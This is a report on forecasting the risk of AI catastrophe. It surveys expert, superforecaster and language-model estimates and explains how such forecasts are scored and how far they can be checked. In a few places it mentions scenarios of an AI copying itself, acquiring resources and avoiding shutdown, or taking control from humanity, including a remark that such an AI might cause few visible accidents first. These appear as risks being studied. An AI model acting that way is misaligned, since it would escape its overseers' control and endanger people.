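One of the most useful questions for narrowing the disagreement between the sides was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A typical pair of opponents disagreed by 22.7 percentage points. Learning the answer would reduce that gap to about 21.5 points on average, weighting each possible answer by its probability. Most of the disagreement was about what would happen after 2030.

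Both sides expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. They disagreed about how fast the consequences would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force determining the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

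When the organisers extended the period to 1,000 years and added outcomes such as the loss of half the population or a severe fall in well-being, the medians were much closer, at 40% for the concerned and 30% for the sceptics. The two sides therefore disagree less about where AI eventually leads than about what it will do by 2100, though the nearer date matters a great deal for decisions made this decade.

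### The 2026 expert panel

The Institute now runs a standing panel that answers a new set of questions every few weeks or months. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026 it asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about catastrophic risks. One question was about a catastrophe, caused directly by AI, that would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave this a 0.3% chance by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

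The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also gives the experts' answers for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks:

| Deadline | Slow progress | No scenario given | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
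| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

The risk in the rapid scenario is five times the risk in the slow one by both 2050 and 2100. Two experts who agree on how dangerous a given AI would be can therefore give very different overall risk estimates if they expect different rates of progress.

The panel experts' median for 2100 is less than half the 12% that AI experts gave for almost the same event in the 2022 tournament. AI Impacts' median rose between 2023 and 2024. Neither comparison is strong evidence of whether experts are growing more worried, because the panel and the tournament recruited different people and the AI Impacts median is sensitive to rounding.

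### AIRO, a panel of language models

On 11 September 2026 the Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a website on which language models forecast the same kinds of events. AIRO uses the models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, with at most one model from each family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. AIRO publishes the unweighted median of the models' probabilities.

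On 10 September, the median forecast for an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity was 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. Forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra).

The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so the other two models' forecasts must add up to 12%, which puts both between 4.5% and 7.5%. Opus 5's forecast was much lower, at 1.5%, but even a forecast of 0.01% would have left the published median at 6%.

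AIRO's figure for 2050 is three times the expert panel's. The two differ much less about other dangers. For a catastrophe from any cause by 2050, AIRO gives 8.5% and the experts 4.2%, which leaves roughly 2.5 and 2.2 percentage points for everything except AI. (Medians don't subtract exactly, so this is only a rough comparison.)

The models also forecast how their answers would change if AI advanced faster than expected. Each model predicted the highest score on the capabilities index six months ahead. If the actual score were at the 75th percentile of that model's prediction, the forecast chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 would be 1.42 times as high, or about 0.7%.

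Automation makes it easy to ask about many events and to repeat the questions whenever the news changes. The Institute trusts the forecasts mainly because one model has matched superforecasters on questions about the near future, which are much easier to check.

### Why agreement among models is weak evidence

Three of AIRO's four models agree fairly closely. This is weaker evidence that they are right than agreement among people who had worked separately, because two companies built all four models and trained them on much of the same text. That text probably includes published estimates of AI risk, and if it overstates or understates the danger, all the models could be wrong in the same direction.

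If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, the formula for clustered test items implies that four models provide as much information as 1.6 independent ones, and 241 models provide about as much as two.

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers AI Impacts' general question, word for word. The models' median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. Among the 1,321 researchers who answered the same question in 2023, the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

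The models seem to have averaged human opinion instead of reproducing its variety. 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and others may have relied on such sources without mentioning them. Kauk concludes that the models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. He warns that AI systems could give users the impression of a consensus that doesn't exist among people.

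Newer models agree with each other more closely than older ones. The standard deviation was 5.5 percentage points among models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 among those released on or after that date. The newer models may understand AI better, or they may share more training data. Kauk's experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. A typical model's estimate was 7.0% at the lowest prices and 13.2% at the highest. AIRO uses only the most capable models, so a similar pattern may explain part of the gap between its forecasts and the experts'. Testing whether the more capable models are also more accurate would require forecasts of events whose outcomes can be checked.

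The models' answers also varied from run to run. Kauk asked each model five times at each setting, and differences between these repeated runs accounted for nearly half of the variation among single answers. Averaging the five runs removed most of this noise.

### Comparing like with like

The studies asked about four different events:

| Event caused by AI | Who answered | Deadline | Median (range) |
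|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Tournament AI experts, 2022 | 2100 | 3% |
| | Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Extinction or permanent collapse | Concerned group, 2023 | 2100 | 20% (2.4% to 55%) |
| | Sceptical group, 2023 | 2100 | 0.12% (0.0001% to 2%) |
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment | AI Impacts survey, 2023 | None | 5% (0% to 70%) |
| | AI Impacts survey, 2024 | None | 10% |
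| | Kauk's 241 language models, 2026 | None | 10% (3.5% to 15.8%) |
| Death of at least 10% of humanity | Tournament AI experts, 2022 | 2100 | 12% |
| | Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 2100 | 2.13% |
| | Expert panel, 2026 | 2050 | 2% |
| | Expert panel, 2026 | 2100 | 5% |
| | AIRO, 2026 | 2050 | 6% (1.5% to 7.5%) |
| | AIRO, 2026 | 2100 | 12.3% |

The ranges for the concerned group, the sceptical group and AIRO cover every answer, while those for the 2023 survey and Kauk's models cover the middle 90%.

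Anything that kills everyone within a few years also kills 10% of humanity, so the second event must be at least as likely as the first. The tournament's medians are consistent with this, and they suggest that the AI experts expected most AI catastrophes to leave survivors. Disempowerment doesn't fit into this order, because AI could take control without killing anyone. An AI researcher can therefore consistently give 10% on the AI Impacts question and 1% for the death of a tenth of humanity.

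The 2026 expert panel gave a much higher probability to a smaller catastrophe, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes US$100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, compared with 2% for the death of a tenth of humanity. The superforecasters, who had been the less worried group in 2022, gave the smaller event a 70% chance.

This also explains much of the apparent conflict between the expert panel and the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, whose experts gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. That is about 70 times the panel's 0.3%, though both could be reported as the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2030. The Delphi study's threshold was a million deaths or US$100 billion in losses, while the panel's was the death of a tenth of humanity, which is more than 800 million people. The Delphi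 figure is also a mean, while the panel's is a median.

### Wording and answer format

The tournament's two surveys of American graduates provide the strongest evidence that the form of a question affects people's estimates. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction fell from 5% to about one in 15 million when the Institute gave examples of unlikely events and asked for odds.

A percentage scale discourages very small answers. Someone who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely may write 1% because it is the smallest whole number above zero, but 1% is 150,000 times as high as one in 15 million. The examples could have caused the opposite error by suggesting that the answer should be very small. The second survey changed both the examples and the format, so it can't show how much each contributed. It does show that most of these respondents had no settled number in mind.

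It isn't clear how far this applies to specialists. The Institute employee who commented on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* expected superforecasters to be less affected because they are more used to reasoning with probabilities. The sceptics in the 2023 study did use very small numbers, and the lowest initial forecast was one in a billion. AI researchers who fill in a survey once have less practice. A survey could test the effect on them by asking a random half for percentages and the other half for odds, then comparing the medians.

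AI researchers do give inconsistent answers when a question changes in other ways. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, respondents gave 2042 as the year when there would be a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when asked about the automation of every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The definitions differ somewhat, but Portfolio reports that AI Impacts doesn't know why the dates are 56 years apart. If researchers' answers about their own field shift by half a century depending on the wording, a difference of a few percentage points in their estimates of extinction risk means little.

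Portfolio mentions a study that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their concerns about AI. Only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because a researcher can think there is a 10% chance of disaster in the long run and still worry more about disinformation, which she sees every day.

### Personal estimates in 2026

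In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He gave no probability. The widely reported figure came from Evan Hubinger, who works on AI alignment at Anthropic and put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports both statements correctly in its text, but its summary attributes to Anthropic researchers an estimate of more than 10% "this decade", which moves the end of Hubinger's forecast period from 2036 to 2030.

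Hubinger's estimate is at least five times the expert panel's median, and it is for a much worse event. The median expert gave a 2% chance that a tenth of humanity would die by 2050, and so at most 2% by 2036.

Other estimates are harder to compare because they leave out the deadline or add a condition. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, without saying by when. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Quoting the 70% without that condition could overstate his overall estimate. For example, if he thought there was an even chance of such measures, and that they would remove the danger completely, his overall estimate would be 35%.

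Dario Amodei's 25% has a similar problem. The Forecasting Research Institute presents it as the chance of human extinction within a few decades, but the Axios article it links to is about his "p(doom)". People use the term sometimes for extinction and sometimes for any very bad outcome from AI.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the probability of extinction at 10% or more. He called that figure "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. He meant that the risk was unacceptable, though the quote alone could be read as disputing the estimate.

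Nanda and Irving were speaking in a series of filmed interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the dangers of AI. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade had published 12 of its 22 interviews with current and former employees of the leading AI companies. Palisade says the sample isn't representative because it approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to accept, and safety teams are overrepresented. Employees who put the risk at, say, one in 10,000 have little reason to give such an interview, and newspapers have little reason to quote them.

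## How far judged probabilities can be checked

In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert thought extinction through AI about eight times as likely as the median superforecaster did. The two groups that debated in 2023 ended up with estimates more than a hundredfold apart. With weather forecasters, we could compare records and trust whoever had done better, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have records only on other questions.

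### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are better on both measures.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that an AI system will pass a certain test this year. If it passes, her Brier score is (0.2 − 1)², or 0.64, and her log score is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. If it doesn't, the scores are 0.04 and 0.22.

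Both are proper scoring rules, so she does best on average by reporting what she believes. If she believes the probability is 20%, she expects a Brier score of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04, or 0.16. Reporting 10% or 30% would raise her expected score to 0.17.

The two rules differ most for very small probabilities:

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, it doesn't | Log, event happens | Log, it doesn't |
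|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 1.61 | 0.22 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 4.6 | 0.01 |
| One in a million | 1.00 | 10^-12 | 13.8 | 0.000001 |
| 0% | 1 | 0 | infinite | 0 |

If the event happens, forecasts of 1% and one in a million get almost equally bad Brier scores, but the log score penalty is three times as large for the one-in-a-million forecast. If the event doesn't happen, which is nearly always the case, the two forecasts get almost the same score under either rule.

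### Calibration and resolution

A calibration table groups a forecaster's answers by the probability she stated and compares each group with what happened. This one covers 300 imaginary questions:

| Stated probability | Questions | Events that happened | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 6 | 6% |
| 20% | 100 | 24 | 24% |
| 70% | 100 | 60 | 60% |

The first two rows are close to perfect calibration. The third suggests overconfidence, because 60 or fewer events in 100 would happen only about 2% of the time if the true rate were 70%. Even 100 questions give only a rough answer for rare events, since six events in 100 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 2% to 13%.

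Good calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. For a set of 300 events of which 90 happened, a forecaster who answered 30% every time would be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing one event from another, and would have a Brier score of 0.21. A forecaster who scored 0.16 on the same events did better because she has resolution, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) instructs language models to aim for both parts of the Brier score, calibration and resolution.

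*False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) gives a rough idea of how well skilled forecasters can distinguish events that will happen from those that won't. When superforecasters set their alarm threshold to catch half of the events that happen, they also raise false alarms for about 16% of those that don't. Ordinary forecasters who catch half raise false alarms for about 31%.

### The tournament's first settled questions

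By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had known answers. These 38 questions covered AI benchmarks, climate technology, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The organisers scored the forecasts on them in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

Experts answering questions in their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th, and the difference was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did 1.82 standard deviations worse than the median participant.

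Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but no such evidence that it beat the trend rule.

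Both groups underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

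Multiplying the probabilities in each column makes the four results together about 65 times as probable on the experts' numbers as on the superforecasters'. But this treats the results as independent, and unexpectedly fast progress in language models could explain all four. If they count as one surprise, the evidence favours the experts by a factor of only two to four.

On climate technology, the experts did worse than the superforecasters. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost US$3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected US$4.50, but the actual cost was US$7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the experts' median forecast was 60 times the true amount and the superforecasters' was 32 times. Experts in both AI and climate technology expected more change than the superforecasters did, which brought them closer to the truth only where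 change was fast. The AI experts' better forecasts may therefore partly reflect a general tendency among experts to expect progress in their own subject.

These results complicate an argument for trusting the superforecasters' lower estimates of catastrophe. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) preferred those estimates partly because there was a little evidence that superforecasters have better track records than specialists. The settled questions show no such advantage overall, and those on AI suggest that specialists were more accurate.

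The Forecasting Research Institute also found correlations close to zero between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100. With 169 participants, the margin of error on a correlation is about ±0.15, so a strong link is unlikely. A moderate link between risk estimates and actual forecasting skill is harder to rule out, because accuracy was scored on 38 questions, several of them related. Luck therefore has a large effect on the scores, which weakens any correlation with them.

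More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by a factor of nine, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09, because both groups thought that outcome very likely.

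### AI systems on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasters. Its questions cover only events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, so, as Epoch AI points out, the answers can't be in a model's training data. Tests on past events lack this protection. *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on several earlier claims that AI had beaten superforecasters, because they relied on questions that had already been settled.

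Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. A program generates the others from databases of share prices, economic statistics and armed conflicts. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, for the human comparison, the organisers gave each person 20 questions chosen at random from a set of 200 and combined the answers.

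In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably matched the superforecasters. The best, from the company Cassi AI, combines several language models with a search for recent news. The Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives a p-value of 0.41 for this system. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. None of these p-values is low enough to show a difference in accuracy, but they don't prove equality either, because a modest difference could also produce them.

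The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the Institute has to extrapolate statistically to compare them with AI systems answering newer questions. It acknowledges that this becomes less reliable over time and plans a new round with superforecasters this autumn. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems have been compared with human forecasts from a single point in time. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the comparison because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the Institute lists the same weakness among its caveats.

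On the questions from markets, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median. In *The copier line*, a pseudonymous analysis, Dominus (2026) compared entrants with the market price supplied with each question. By 11 August, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters. Of those with enough settled market questions, 442 had done worse than the price, and none had beaten it once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close to the price's accuracy. An entrant could therefore have done about as well as either by copying the price, but there is no comparable price for a catastrophe in 2050.

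The Forecasting Research Institute offers the ForecastBench result as a reason to take AI systems' forecasts of catastrophe seriously. But Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the settled questions are skewed towards the shortest time horizons. The superforecasters' reputation also comes from a limited range of questions, more than 400 of them over four years, in tournaments funded by American intelligence agencies. Tetlock and colleagues explain that the organisers chose events that experts thought 10% to 90% likely, because forecasters can't show much skill on nearly certain questions. In 2022 they wrote that nobody had tested whether the same selection and training produce good forecasts of rare disasters, and that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit to shrink towards zero as events become rarer.

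### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster's track record can't be used to tell whether they exaggerate very small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer questions about two different sets of events. The true probabilities in each set are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of getting a better log score than G, and on the order of a trillion for a better Brier score.

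They worked in orders of magnitude and dropped the constants. Putting these back makes the problem look harder. If ε is G's floor of 0.01 and an event's true probability p is below it, G's expected log score is worse than F's by:

p × ln(p ÷ ε) + (1 − p) × ln[(1 − p) ÷ (1 − ε)]

Averaged over all events, including the 99% on which F and G behave identically, the gap is about ε²/4, or 0.000025 per event. The log scores themselves have a variance of 0.25 per event, because some questions are harder than others and some outcomes are surprising. With N events each, F has a 95% chance of being ahead when:

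ε²/4 = 1.645 × √(2 × 0.25 ÷ N)

This gives an N of about 2 billion. For the Brier score, the gap is ε³/3 and the variance is 0.039, so N is about 2 trillion.

Nearly all of those forecasts serve to average out the luck of having different questions. A tournament can remove that luck by asking both forecasters the same ones. Their scores are then identical on every event with a true probability of 1% or more, so only the others matter. On those, G does slightly worse whenever nothing happens and better whenever the event happens. The organisers can save even more effort by asking only about events with true probabilities below 1%:

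| Test | Forecasts needed, log score | Forecasts needed, Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different events, all probabilities | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Same events, all probabilities | 140,000 | 100,000 |
| Same events, all below 1% | 1,400 | 1,000 |

(Only about seven events would happen in a test of 1,400, which is too few for the normal approximation behind the first row, so the other rows include a correction.)

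Organisers don't know the true probabilities, so they would have to pick events that are clearly rare. They could also run a simpler check that needs no second forecaster. By the rule of three, if someone gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and 1% is right, the chance that none happens is only about 5%. This check would quickly expose someone who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million. G is harder to catch because many of the events G puts at 1% really have probabilities of 0.5% or more.

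Insurers and engineers deal with thousands of rare events, so Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in concluding that systematic overestimation of tail risks is "simply empirically undetectable". But for AI catastrophe, nobody has hundreds of comparable, independent questions with known answers. Tournament organisers can ask about extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100, but these are three deadlines for one event. Even 300 differently worded questions would be little better than one if they all depended on whether humans lose control of AI. If a forecaster gave each of them a 1% probability and was right, there would be about a 99% chance that none came true. If the true probability was one in a million, that chance would be almost 100%, so seeing none come true would hardly help to show which figure was right.

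Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the log score encourages high estimates, because a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens can never recover her score. They suggest that someone with only a range in mind should report its upper end. If a forecaster thinks that 1%, one in 10,000 and one in a million are equally plausible, the log score rewards her for reporting their mean, about 0.34%, which is over 30 times the middle value. But 0.34% is also the probability at which she should consider a bet on the event fair, so the rule hasn't made her exaggerate. The objection matters more for readers, who may wrongly take 0.34% to be the value she finds most plausible.

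### Seed questions and practice with rare events

Forecasters can't build a track record on catastrophe questions, so researchers have looked for other questions to test them on. One option is Cooke's seed questions, which for AI experts could cover recent benchmark scores or last year's losses from ransomware. These test whether experts know the limits of their knowledge on ordinary questions in their field. Weighting their catastrophe estimates by the results assumes that experts who are well calibrated on the seed questions are also well calibrated about events unlike any in the test.

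Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good forecasting record makes someone's estimate of AI risk more believable. They imagine an excellent election forecaster who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Her record wouldn't make the claim more believable. Most AI forecasters have more relevant records than hers, because someone who has correctly predicted AI progress has shown knowledge of at least one thing that the risk depends on. But in the 2022 tournament, weighting participants by their accuracy would have changed the group's estimates little, because both the worried and the unworried included accurate forecasters.

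Seed questions would be more informative if they were more like questions about catastrophe. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* mentions a 2014 report by Gary Ackerman in which biosecurity experts and futurists estimated the probability of biological attacks by various groups between 2013 and 2022. That period is over, so researchers can now score these forecasts, which have a long horizon and are related to mass harm.

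Organisers could also test how people handle very small probabilities. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose training exercises in simulated worlds, where participants would practise with probabilities below 1%. A simulation can supply the 1,400 rare events that history doesn't, and so show who habitually avoids going below 1%, but it can't test what anyone knows about AI.

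### Short-range precursors

Some forecasts concern events that might come before a catastrophe. Karger and colleagues suggest arranging these in a conditional tree, which starts with a question that will be settled within a few years and branches towards the long-range outcome. In their example, the first question is whether AI will score above 70% on a set of programming problems by 2030. If it does, their imaginary forecasters give a 45% chance that annual world economic growth exceeds 15% by 2045, and if it doesn't, they give a 10% chance. Whether the Red Sox will win the 2030 World Series would be a bad first question, because the chance of rapid growth would be 15% either way.

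They measure the quality of a first question with an evidence ratio:

|average forecast if A − average forecast if not A| ÷ (ε + average spread of forecasts within the two branches)

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The ratio is high when the answer to A would change forecasts a lot and forecasters agree about what would follow. It measures how informative the forecasters *think* the question is, so a question can have a high ratio and still be irrelevant if they share a mistaken theory about how AI leads to catastrophe.

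Once the outcomes of precursor events are known, we can see who predicted the early steps towards catastrophe correctly. Using this record to judge forecasts of catastrophe itself assumes that the later steps hold as well, and most of the disagreement in the 2023 debate was about those later steps. Two forecasters could both correctly predict an AI's programming score for 2030 and still give probabilities that differ a hundredfold for what such an AI will do.

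Errors can also change direction as the horizon lengthens. Halperin and Mazlish studied economic forecasts for 89 countries, some going back to 1989. They found that forecasters adjusted too little to news when predicting up to a year ahead, and too much when predicting two or more years ahead. A forecaster who reacted more strongly to news because of her short-range record would make her long-range forecasts worse. The reversal in these forecasts occurred between one year and two in a field with decades of data, so a good record on AI benchmarks a year ahead is weak evidence of which way a forecast for 2100 is wrong.

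### Smaller harms

Forecasts of smaller AI disasters can be scored sooner than forecasts of large ones. AIRO, the panel of language models, forecasts AI incidents at several levels of severity, including 100,000 deaths or US$220 billion in damage, over horizons as short as six months. If AI begins to cause serious accidents regularly, these forecasts will have a track record within a few years.

To estimate the probability of a catastrophe from that record, an assessor has to assume something about how quickly harms become rarer as they get larger. For asteroids, astronomers can work out much of this relationship from physics. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency depends on energy, so they can estimate the frequency of impacts far larger than any on record.

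Nobody has such a model for AI. Suppose AI incidents that kill at least 50 people start happening once every five years. An incident that killed 800 million people, about a tenth of humanity, would be 16 million times as large. It would happen once in 80 million years if frequency falls in proportion to size (an exponent of 1), or once in 20,000 years if frequency falls with the square root of size (an exponent of 0.5). An exponent estimated from 20 incidents would have a margin of error of about 44%, so an estimate of 0.75 would be compatible with both exponents.

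The extrapolation also assumes that large and small harms come from the same process. That is plausible for cyberattacks, where a bigger loss may just mean more victims, but less so for loss of control, because an AI that could permanently take power from humanity might cause few visible accidents beforehand.

### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event on the assumption that another happens. One example is AIRO's forecast that an AI catastrophe by 2030 would be 1.42 times as likely if progress were faster. Whether that condition is met depends on the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index on 10 March 2027, for which the models' median forecast was 176.

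In March, anyone will be able to check the forecast of the score. If the score reaches the 75th percentile of the models' predictions, they can also check whether the models raise their risk estimates by roughly the predicted factor of 1.42, after allowing for other news. That tests whether the models are consistent over time. It can't show whether 1.42 was the right factor, because a model whose estimate of the risk is completely wrong could still revise it exactly as predicted.

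Conditional forecasts are also easy to mistake for estimates of cause and effect. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of compulsory face masks during the Covid-19 pandemic. A forecaster might expect more deaths if the government makes masks compulsory, even if she is sure that masks save lives, because governments are more likely to act when an outbreak is severe. Similarly, an AI expert could give a higher risk of catastrophe if governments halt AI development, since a halt would probably follow an alarming incident. To isolate the policy's effect, Karger and colleagues ask what would happen if the policy took effect immediately with everything else unchanged. This makes the question clearer, but nobody can check the answer afterwards, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the government had chosen differently.

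### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring lets organisers score forecasts without waiting for the outcome. They divide skilled forecasters into two teams and reward each person for predicting the other team's median forecast, so a forecast about 2100 gets a score within days. If everyone expects the other team to try to forecast accurately, the best strategy is to do the same.

Rewarding forecasters only for agreeing with each other doesn't ensure that they research the question carefully. Karger and colleagues give the example of three forecasters who win a prize only if they all give the same number of deaths from pandemics in the next century. They could all make no effort and write 0, all do a quick search and write 100 million, or all do careful research and write 500 million. In each case, a forecaster who changed her answer alone would lose the prize. The first two outcomes are ruled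 out if the others know that at least one of the three always does the careful research, and if they all expect that research to lead to the same answer.

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on ten questions about Covid-19, the weather, share prices and similar quantities, all settled less than four weeks later. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group could win money for being close to the truth, another for being close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the third could win only by lottery. The panel itself had 17 members. The scores below are relative to the average of the lottery group, and lower is better:

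| Group | People | Median error, best guesses | Median error, full ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Rewarded for accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Rewarded for matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On best guesses, people rewarded for accuracy and people rewarded for matching the superforecasters did not differ significantly (p = 0.40), and both groups did better than the lottery group. On full ranges, the group rewarded for accuracy did slightly better than the group rewarded for matching the superforecasters (p = 0.03).

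The experiment shows that predicting what good forecasters will say can be nearly as useful as predicting the facts, at least when those forecasters have good information about the facts, as superforecasters do when they can look up last week's Covid-19 cases. For forecasts of catastrophe, the method assumes that more research brings people closer to the truth and that their errors are independent. In the method's mathematical model, each forecaster receives a signal that is right on average. If all the signals are ten times too high, perhaps because everyone has read the same books, the forecasters will agree on a figure ten times too high and still score very well.

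Forecasters may also find ways to match each other's estimates without doing research. The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards such matching, for its long-range questions and then published the medians. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that participants in a future tournament could start from those medians and adjust them slightly. The range of estimates would then narrow even if no one had learned more about AI.

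The tournament participants who estimated lower risks were better at predicting other people's forecasts, and *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* treats this as one reason to believe their estimates. This is weak evidence, because predicting what other forecasters think is a different skill from predicting what AI will do.

Researchers can measure how quickly reciprocal scores lose their value at longer horizons. Karger and colleagues propose "shadowing", in which forecasters answer every long-range question twice, once about the event and once about the other team's median. As the events are settled after one, five and ten years, the organisers can see whether the people who predicted the other team's median well also predicted the events well. Karger and colleagues expect reciprocal forecasts to lose accuracy more slowly than direct ones, because forecasters know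 they will soon be scored on them, but they say that nobody yet knows how fast either will lose accuracy.

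## Whether unobservable risks should get a single number

Nobody can check a forecast of AI catastrophe in time to use it, but governments have to decide now how much to spend on prevention. In July 2024, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that policymakers should give the published probabilities no weight. They don't object to such forecasts as research, or to companies using them. Their case against using them in public policy has four premises:

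1. Nothing like human extinction through AI has ever happened, so past cases can't supply a probability.
2. Nobody has a tested theory from which to calculate one.
3. Forecasters can't show that they are good at estimating such risks.
4. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons that they can examine.

If the first three hold, a published probability is a guess, and under the fourth a guess can't justify a costly rule.

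### Past cases to compare with

Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tried to find reference classes for the arrival of superhuman AI. The resulting starting estimates for AI control over the resources humans now hold run from 5% to 60%. Those for human extinction by 2070 run from one in 10,000 to one in six. Some of the classes, with their figures for a fifty-year period, are:

| Reference class | What it measures | Range | Weighted mean |
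|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | Share of other species that die out | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids and bioweapons | Chance of human extinction | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Chance of human extinction | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Cars, medicines and other products | Share with a serious defect | Almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
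| Governments and companies | Share of resources they control | 4.7% to 50% | 20% |

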